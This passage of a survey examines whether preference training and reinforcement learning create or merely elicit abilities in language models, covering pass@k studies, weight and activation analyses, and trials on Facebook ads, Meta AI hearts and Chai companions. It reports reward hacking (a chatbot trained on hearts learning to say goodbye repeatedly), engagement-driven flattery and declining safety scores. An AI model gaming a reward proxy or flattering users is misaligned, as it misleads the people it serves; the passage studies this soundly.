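Both studies relied heavily on ratings of chat answers, which reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples for each task and scored them on tests with answer keys. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

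They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's almost never, so choosing by win rate alone would have meant picking the model that was worse at mathematics.

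Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on Llama 2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* and added another. They kept the base model unchanged except for its output layer, which they trained to copy the assistant's choices. This can replace one word with another, but it doesn't change the earlier layers, which relate different parts of a text to each other.

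| Version of Llama 2 | School maths, 7B | School maths, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| New output layer only | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Full assistant | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

The prompt and the LIMA examples recovered less than half of the assistant's gain in mathematics. The new output layer recovered 58% of the mathematics gain on average, along with 78% of the gain in truthfulness and all of the gain in safety. In a problem about the price of pastries, the base model with the new layer laid out its steps much as the assistant did and multiplied correctly, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the assistant got the correct total of 694. Chen and colleagues see the remaining gap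 as evidence that alignment involves more than style. These assistants went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the gap reflects both stages.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because the hypothesis lacks a precise definition. They propose measuring the length, in bits, of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or compressed weight changes, so evidence from all three can be compared on one scale. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that a base model lets short programs reach high scores on many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

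On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program about 280 times as long reached only 78.4%.

The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score as a base model. After all its later training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. Pretraining had made a good score possible, and later training greatly shortened the program needed to get it. But later training also raised the best achievable score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, another open model. The later training included this test's practice problems, which may explain part of the effect. The program lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist that nobody has found.

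Similar evidence exists outside mathematics. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked base models whether everyday moral claims were true, for example that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. When asked directly, the base models did worse than the corresponding assistants, and one barely beat chance. The researchers then searched, without using any human labels, for a logically consistent set of true-or-false labels in which the base model could predict each label from the rest. These labels matched crowd workers' judgements at least 81% of the time, more often than the assistants' answers did. On a second benchmark, models trained on human labels still did better.

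The base models had apparently learned much of what the crowd thought but did not express it when asked. However, recognising a common moral judgement is easier than acting on it in a conversation, and preference training is meant to affect how the model acts.

### Counting problems solved in many attempts

The most direct test of whether the pretrained model already had an ability is to sample several answers to each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and with a large k it estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

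Suppose model A solves each problem 5% of the time, while model B solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 5 | 14 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 23% | 51% | 99% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If training turned A into B, a user who asks each question once would get ten times as many correct answers, but the model could no longer solve half the problems. Training can therefore make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it solves. Ordinary accuracy (pass@1) can't show this narrowing, because a model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 as B, 50%, but a pass@100 of practically 100%.

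### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of narrowing in models trained with verifiable rewards. A program checked the answers, so the training didn't use the preferences of a human or AI grader. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning, giving both the same prompt with no solved examples.

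The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem. The base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong results on the AIME competition, began nearly 30% ahead of their base models there but still fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, also tended to fall during training, even while ordinary accuracy rose. The researchers measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models and concluded that the base models could already produce them.

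Lucky guesses could inflate results at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but base models also overtook trained ones on coding tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test. However, the starting models for the coding tasks already had some training as assistants.

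Imitation of a stronger model's solutions had the opposite effect, and often widened the range of problems a model could solve.

### Longer training, hints and combined skills

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why reinforcement learning does little to improve a model on the hardest problems. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are equal and the model is not updated. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts will produce a success in only about 3% of groups of eight, so it contributes almost nothing to training.

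One remedy is to show the model a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, the model attempts every training problem 256 times, and the results are used to sort the problems by difficulty. The model then learns to imitate a teacher model's solutions to only 20 problems, 10 that it can barely solve and 10 that are slightly too hard for it, before training with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five starting models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5.

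This shows that the range can widen, but the new information came from the teacher. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, claims that reinforcement learning alone can widen the range if it runs long enough under careful control. If that is right, the ceiling that Yue and colleagues observed reflects how developers usually train models rather than a limit of the method. Cai and colleagues also point to studies in which reinforcement learning looks better when researchers assess the reasoning as well as the final answer.

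A model can also gain a new ability by combining skills it already had. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not practised. They learned balanced trees first and remained unreliable on trees where most of the calculations are in the right-hand branch.

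*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. The researchers joined pairs of existing problems into harder ones, trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three. Averaged over eight attempts, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of the chains, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These averages measure reliability, and the models trained on the original problems alone might have solved many more chains in a few hundred attempts.

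When a model gets better at solving chains of problems, part of the gain can come from solving each problem more reliably, which compounds along the chain. But combining skills also adds its own difficulties. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between handling longer chains, switching from one skill to another, and using a result from much earlier in the solution.

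### From verifiable rewards to human judgements

Much of this probably carries over to RLHF, because its reinforcement learning loop also reinforces only what the model writes.

The two kinds of reward differ, however, when every attempt fails. A checker gives eight wrong answers the same zero, but a reward model will almost always score them differently, so training still pushes the model in some direction. If graders recognise and value sound partial steps, that push may bring the model closer to a solution. If they can't follow the working, training favours the most appealing wrong answer, which may not help the model or may make it worse.

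Researchers rarely publish pass@k curves from before and after training on human preferences, so it is unclear how often each of these happens. Most of the relevant evidence is about the variety of a model's answers, which affects how much the model gains from extra attempts.

### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to prompts unlike those in training, but gave less varied answers. These findings are compatible because a model that has settled on one dependable way of answering can apply it to unfamiliar prompts and still write much the same thing each time.

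Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a model trained with DPO for many two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model frequently gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

They trace this to the strength of the KL penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a share p of graders prefers the first, then the ideal policy has these odds of giving the first:

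( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a common choice, training turns an 80 to 20 preference into odds of about a million to one, and even a 60 to 40 preference into odds of 58 to 1. Suppose that 60% of graders prefer one technique for geometry problems and 40% prefer another, and that a certain problem can be solved only with the less popular one. In ten attempts, the starting model would almost certainly try that technique at least once, while the trained model would do so only about 16% of the time.

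It may seem odd to blame the KL penalty, since without it the ideal policy would always give the top-scoring answer. The argument is that one coefficient does two jobs:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of −log π_ref over the policy's answers) − (entropy of π)

The first term of the KL penalty penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The second subtracts the entropy, which measures how varied the trained model's answers are, and so rewards variety. A developer who lowers the penalty's coefficient, β, to give the reward more influence weakens both effects. Slocum and colleagues give each term its own coefficient, so a developer can keep more variety without tying the trained model more closely to the reference model.

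They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a large set of AI-graded comparisons, with 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, the more varied version beat it by 10% at 128 attempts and needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result at 128. This is close to a pass@k study of preference training, but it compares two forms of DPO. It shows that a model solves fewer hard problems when it loses variety, but not whether DPO left the model able to solve fewer problems than before.

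Graders could also reduce variety without disagreeing about anything, simply by liking familiar text. Suppose that the reward includes a small bonus equal to c times the log of an answer's probability under the reference model. For answers of equal quality, the ideal policy is then proportional to

π_ref^(1 + c/β)

With c = 0.02 and β = 0.01, or c = 0.2 and β = 0.1, training cubes the starting probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. Two equally good answers that began at 60% and 40% end at 77% and 23%. The calculation shows only that a mild preference for familiar answers would be enough to produce this shift. Studies of graders are needed to measure how strong that preference is.

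### Teaching facts with preference pairs

If preference training could teach a model a fact that appeared nowhere in its pretraining text, that would be a good counterexample to the elicitation view. This is possible in principle with DPO, because the winning answer doesn't have to come from the model. A developer can put the new fact in the winning answer and the old one in the losing answer, and researchers have used this approach to edit single facts.

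Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used preference pairs to update facts on a larger scale. They first continued the model's pretraining on synthetic text about the new facts. They then paired a reference answer, as the preferred one, with the model's own answer to the same question. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer already agreed with the reference on the facts, so the model had learned much of the knowledge from the continued pretraining.

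Ordinary DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy, because it kept making correct answers less likely when they differed from the preferred answers only in style. The researchers used a judge model to find such pairs and reversed them, so that the model's own correct answer became the preferred one. They also weighted the reversed pairs so that the effects on style would cancel. If two pairs out of five differ in fact and three only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of two thirds, so the three together have the same total weight as the other two. Accuracy improved with this change. On a test of facts that change over time, the model reached 98.2% and gave the old or the new fact according to the period in the question.

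This is a weak counterexample at best. The winning answers contained correct facts, so the preference stage could have taught some of them. But ordinary DPO used the same winning answers and gained nothing, which the researchers take as a sign that their method improved the retrieval of stored facts. Even in edits to single facts, the new information comes from the text of the winning answer, which somebody had to supply, and the judgement that this answer is better adds much less.

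### Whether a reliable success is a new ability

To call an ability "already there", we need a cut-off for how often the model must succeed. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would contain the solution to any problem. They chose numbers of attempts that are practical for a laboratory. People usually apply a stricter standard to each other. For example, few teachers would say a pupil can solve equations after one success in 20 tries.

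The value of a rare success depends on whether anyone can recognise it. A programmer with good unit tests can run model A from the earlier example 100 times and keep whatever passes. For that programmer, the ability was there before training, and turning A into B would be a loss. Someone asking about a medical symptom has no such test. If about five of 100 answers are right, this person is little better off than with no answers at all. Training that made the right answer the usual one would therefore give the model an ability that it had, for practical purposes, lacked.

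The distinction matters most to a developer deciding how to improve a weak model. If the model seldom succeeds on its first attempt but often succeeds within 100 attempts, training with a reward that reliably identifies good answers can probably make it much more useful. If it usually fails even with 100 attempts, new training text, a teacher's solutions or a stronger base model are more likely to help.

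## Measurements inside the model

Sampling can show that a base model occasionally solves a problem, but not what training changed to make it succeed more often. Researchers who have copies of a model from before and after training can look for that change directly by comparing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. They can also give both copies the same text and compare the activations, the numbers each layer computes from it.

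Comparing weights takes only subtraction, but a single weight has no readable meaning. Activations are easier to interpret. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, that uses activations to predict a property of a text, such as whether it is insulting. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by activation patching, which means copying some activations from one model into the other and checking whether the output changes.

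### How DPO made a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced the effect of DPO on GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 units called neurons. When the incoming activations match a neuron's trigger pattern, the neuron adds its output pattern to them, making some words more likely and others less likely.

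The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, then searched for the neurons whose output best matched the probe. Many of these neurons promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one such neuron's output pattern while the model wrote lowered the average toxicity of its text from 0.453 to 0.305, as scored by an automatic detector.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 with DPO on machine-generated pairs. In each pair, the model's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence was labelled as preferred over one steered towards toxicity, without any human comparing the two. The toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell to 0.208.

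The toxic neurons were still there after DPO, and their output patterns had hardly changed. All the weights were nearly the same as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. But the toxic neurons were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the activations away from the patterns that trigger these neurons. When the researchers made a few of them easier to trigger, without retraining the model, toxicity returned to 0.458, so DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

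The reversal test is good evidence for this, since it would have failed if training had erased the ability. The account of which neurons mattered was less complete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee also worked on, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each pretrained model to their activity levels after DPO reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only 2.5 to 17% in the larger models.

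Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity, and the rest moved them towards it. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity promoted toxic words and became less active, while others opposed such words and became more active. Patching all the toxicity-reducing neurons together reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model and overshot it in two, probably because it left out the neurons that pushed the other way.

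### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted how many weights had changed in published models. They treated a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. About half the models had been trained with DPO or a related preference method (KTO, SimPO or ORPO), although the paper's title refers to reinforcement learning.

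| Training | Model | Weights counted as unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training (DPO) | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| Preference training (DPO) | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| Preference training (KTO) | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | Mistral 7B | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning for mathematics (PPO) | Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning for mathematics (GRPO) | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
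| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (GRPO) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Several | 6–15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91.2% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers | Two models | 7–8% |

The last two rows suggest that the algorithm matters less than the training text. Imitation left most weights unchanged when the examples came from the model itself, and DPO changed nearly all of them when the answers were unlike anything the model would write. The KL penalty made almost no difference in a direct test. The only PPO model in the survey was trained for mathematics, so the survey has no example of InstructGPT's recipe.

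The researchers also repeated a DPO run while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The new model averaged 41.9 on five tests, slightly higher than the first model's 40.3. Training only the weights that had visibly changed was therefore enough to produce the improvement.

### Why unchanged weights may have changed

Many of the weights counted as unchanged had probably changed by too little to show. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding erases an update of 0.00003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that training software can keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which such updates add up. Reinforcement learning also tends to use smaller updates than supervised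 fine-tuning, because larger ones make it unstable, so rounding erases more of them.

Two experiments support this explanation. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of reinforcement learning and found that the apparent lack of change arose when the software converted weights to the less precise format. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a more precise format. The resulting models performed just as well, but no large group of weights stayed the same.

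The difference between training methods remains after accounting for the number format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. These counts are best read as a rough measure of how small the updates were, not as evidence of which parts of the model took part in learning.

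These rounding studies concern reinforcement learning. DPO may have a further reason for small updates. Two answers to the same prompt are usually similar, and where both depend on a weight in the same way, DPO's push towards the preferred answer and its push away from the rejected one cancel. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the resulting pushes in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In a representative comparison, over 90% were close to zero, compared with 4 to 20% in supervised fine-tuning. Many small pushes can still add up over a full training run, as they evidently did when DPO used unfamiliar answers.

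### Why training on its own answers makes a model forget less

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why some training damages a model's other skills. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, using either imitation of example answers or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct ones. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty or human preferences. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on six unrelated tests, while those trained by imitation lost much more.

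A task usually has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning and imitation can shift a model toward different ones. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.30, correct answer B with probability 0.10 and wrong answers the rest of the time. Reinforcing every correct answer keeps the ratio of A to B, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Imitating a teacher who always writes B changes them to 0 and 1. Both resulting models are always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

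This distance, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in an image-recognition experiment small enough to run to completion, and 71% in the language models. Both figures average the distance over the starting model's answers rather than the trained model's. When the image model was trained to imitate example labels chosen to minimise the distance, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

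They also separated the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of training on bad answers. Reinforcing only the model's correct answers preserved its other skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A model trained with SimPO, a preference method, on pairs of good and bad answers from other sources forgot about as much as one trained by imitation. DPO on other models' answers may cause similar forgetting, although, unlike SimPO, it uses a reference model.

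Standard RLHF trains on the model's own answers, but InstructGPT still got worse at reading and translation during PPO. A learned reward can keep rising as the model moves away from its starting point, while a reward that only marks answers right or wrong stops changing the model once its answers are correct.

### Features in base and chat models

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into thousands of patterns, called features, rather than looking for one property such as toxicity. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers try to name each one by reading the texts that activate it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so researchers can't simply compare feature 500 in the base model with feature 500 in the trained one. A crosscoder avoids this problem by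 learning one shared list of features for both models. Each feature has one pattern in the base model and another in the trained model. If the base model's pattern is zero, the feature appears to be new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that many of these apparently new features weren't new. The usual crosscoder penalises the size of each pattern, so it can shrink a pattern to zero for the base model even though the base model uses it. It can also describe the same concept through different features in the two models. When the researchers checked how well the 3,176 apparently new features accounted for the base model's activations, most did not qualify as new. The comparison covers chat training as a whole, so the results can't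 be attributed to preference training alone.

A crosscoder trained without that penalty gave more reliable results. Its chat-only features responded to requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for an answer of a certain length. About 40% of these features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

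To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few words of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the top features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. All features together closed 78% of the gap for those first words but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not describe mattered at least as much as the part it described.

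In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three small open assistants, using a public set of comparisons, and tested how well a probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the two easier to tell apart, and PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made them harder to tell apart in two of the three models.

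These internal differences did not match the quality of the answers. On a chat test scored out of 10 by an AI judge, the Llama model went from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO, which made the probe do worse, and to 6.31 after KTO, which made it do better. ORPO also made the probe do worse, but it cut the score to 2.12. The starting models had already received chat training, and the researchers trained only the attention layers, which move information between words, so full preference training of a base model might have different effects.

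### What small internal changes imply

Training that changes few weights, or changes them only slightly, can still teach a model something, because small changes can add up. Suppose a neuron receives 1,024 inputs, each +1 or −1, through weights of +0.02 or −0.02. If the signs are unrelated, most of the products cancel and the total is typically about 0.64 in size. Training then moves every weight by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the total for one particular set of inputs. That total rises by 1.02, enough to switch the neuron on, while the totals for unrelated sets move by about 0.03. The old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of about 0.999.

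The experiments also show a weak link between the size of an internal change and its effect. In Lee and colleagues' model, the weights after training looked almost identical to the original ones but produced less than half the toxicity. In the image experiment, the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and the size of the activation changes accounted for little more. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes, though few, could affect almost every direction in which a layer's activations can vary. The most visible part of a change also may not be the part that matters. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) distinguishes the parts of a preference-training update that stand out in the finished weights from those that are sufficient for learning.

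Finding the same features before and after training doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability. A model might represent every number in a sum and still lose the running total between steps. Training that fixed this would give it a useful new ability without adding a feature. But a new feature may reflect only the chat format, since a base model has little use for the markers between turns. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that the model now uses in different situations.

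A stronger test is to produce the trained behaviour in the pretrained model without training it. Yang and colleagues did this for toxicity by slightly adjusting the activity of a pretrained model's neurons, according to whether each neuron's output pointed towards toxicity or away from it. This lowered toxicity as much as DPO in one model and more in the other three, with a slightly worse score on a test of ordinary text. The pretrained models evidently already had the ability to write less toxic text. Researchers could try the same kind of edit on a skill such as mathematics. A success would show that preference training wasn't needed to create the ability. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the researchers might have edited the wrong activations.

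## Evidence from products and users

To find out whether people get more done with a trained model, somebody has to give it to people who have work of their own and observe the results, rather than rely on weights, activations or test scores. Companies with popular products can do this easily, since they can serve different models to different users at the same time.

The most convincing study design compares two versions of the same model that differ only in the feedback training. Researchers assign users to a version at random, because people who seek out a new model probably differ from those who don't. They then measure an outcome that wasn't used in the training. If a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings then receives more of them, the training has worked, but the ratings alone don't show that its advice improved.

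Companies mostly record engagement, meaning how much people use a product and how they react to it, which may not show whether the product did what users needed. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The task succeeds only if the formula ends up working, and the company's logs may not show whether it does. A reply that fixes the formula ends the conversation after one message, probably without a rating. A reply that nearly fixes it may lead to six more messages, so time spent rises when the model does worse. A friendly reply may get a thumbs up before the user discovers that the formula still fails. The user may return the next day because the chatbot was useful, because it was pleasant, or because the error is still there.

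### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has a tool that suggests variations on the text an advertiser writes for a Facebook ad, and the advertiser picks which ones to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind this tool on the performance of past ads.

Advertisers had long tested several wordings of one advertisement while keeping the picture and the target audience the same. The researchers turned these tests into preference pairs, in which the preferred text was the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). They fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained the language model with PPO and a KL penalty. They also penalized length, because the model tended to write texts that were too long. A reward model trained to predict click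 rates directly was worse at identifying which of two similar texts would do better.

The trial ran for ten weeks in 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly assigned each advertiser's tool to use either a comparison model, which had only learned to imitate rewritten advertisements, or the new model, AdLlama, which was the same model after the extra training. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the comparison model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% interval for that increase from less than 1% to about 13%, so it is fairly clear that AdLlama raised the rate, but not by how much.

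Although the training also used clicks, the trial was a real test of the reward model because the researchers counted actual clicks on new advertisements. The improvement was therefore not just in the reward model's predictions, as it can be with over-optimisation. But the researchers didn't measure anything else an advertiser might want. Jiang and colleagues call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

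Some of the extra clicks could have come from having more versions of the text rather than better ones. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, against 16.8 in the other group, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, but the extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, and it favours those that perform best.

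Both models also started from Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through RLHF, so the trial measures what another round of training adds for one narrow purpose, not what preference training adds to a pretrained model. The clicks came from people who saw the advertisements, not from the advertisers using the tool. More clicks help an advertiser, but the trial does not show whether those people were better off.

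### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether Meta AI users would add a heart to a reply. Users do this by holding down on the reply, and the company calls it a Love Reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in the million replies they used for training, to give the reward model enough examples.

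They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. This correlation doesn't show that a model trained to earn hearts will keep more users, because people who like a chatbot will tend both to give it hearts and to come back.

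The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. All three had rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements, and differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Users got one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
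| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

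Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing a goodbye were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The heavily trained model learned to say goodbye, and sometimes did so turn after turn, mostly when a user's message was unclear. The reward model had correctly learned that goodbyes and hearts occur together, but users give the heart because the conversation was good and is over, so saying goodbye earlier doesn't make the conversation better.

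The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Safety scores fell in both versions trained for hearts. In their introduction, Han and colleagues claim a 28% gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with their own results for the heavily trained model.

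The 16% fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because it is based on scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model. These scores have no natural zero, so a percentage change in them has no fixed meaning. The trial did not measure whether users got worse help. The evidence for the 9.7% gain is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.034 suggests, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user may send many.

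Before this training, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts across ten earlier models, none of them trained for hearts. A score can be a very good predictor for models that were not optimised to raise it and still reward goodbyes when a model is trained to do so.

### Companion chatbots and return visits

A companion chatbot's task is arguably to entertain, so engagement comes closer to what the user wants. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports trials on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

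The chatbot was GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels. The researchers trained a small reward model on users' behaviour, had the chatbot write four candidate replies each time, and showed the user the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 4. The researchers never changed the chatbot's weights in response to feedback, so any gain came from replies it could already write.

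One study compared three versions of a chatbot, each with a different reward model, with a fourth version that had none. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a new one, and the third predicted both together. Each version had its own group of new users for 30 days.

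| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back, so a company that measured only conversation length would have picked the wrong one, even by its own commercial standard. The margins of error are about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance, but the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is less likely to be.

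In one respect this is the cleanest trial of the group, because the underlying chatbot was identical in every arm and nobody trained the reward model on 30-day returns. But it measured only engagement. Irvine and colleagues assume that people return because they enjoy the conversations, and they didn't measure whether users were happier or lonelier after a month. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people whose chatbot endorsed their side of a quarrel were more eager to return to it and less willing to repair the relationship.

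The percentages are also relative. If 10% of ordinary new users were still active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to 13%, but the researchers don't give the starting rate. They work for or with the company, and their text still has placeholders for some numbers, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of user feedback making a widely used assistant worse. Almost everything known about the cause comes from two accounts by OpenAI.

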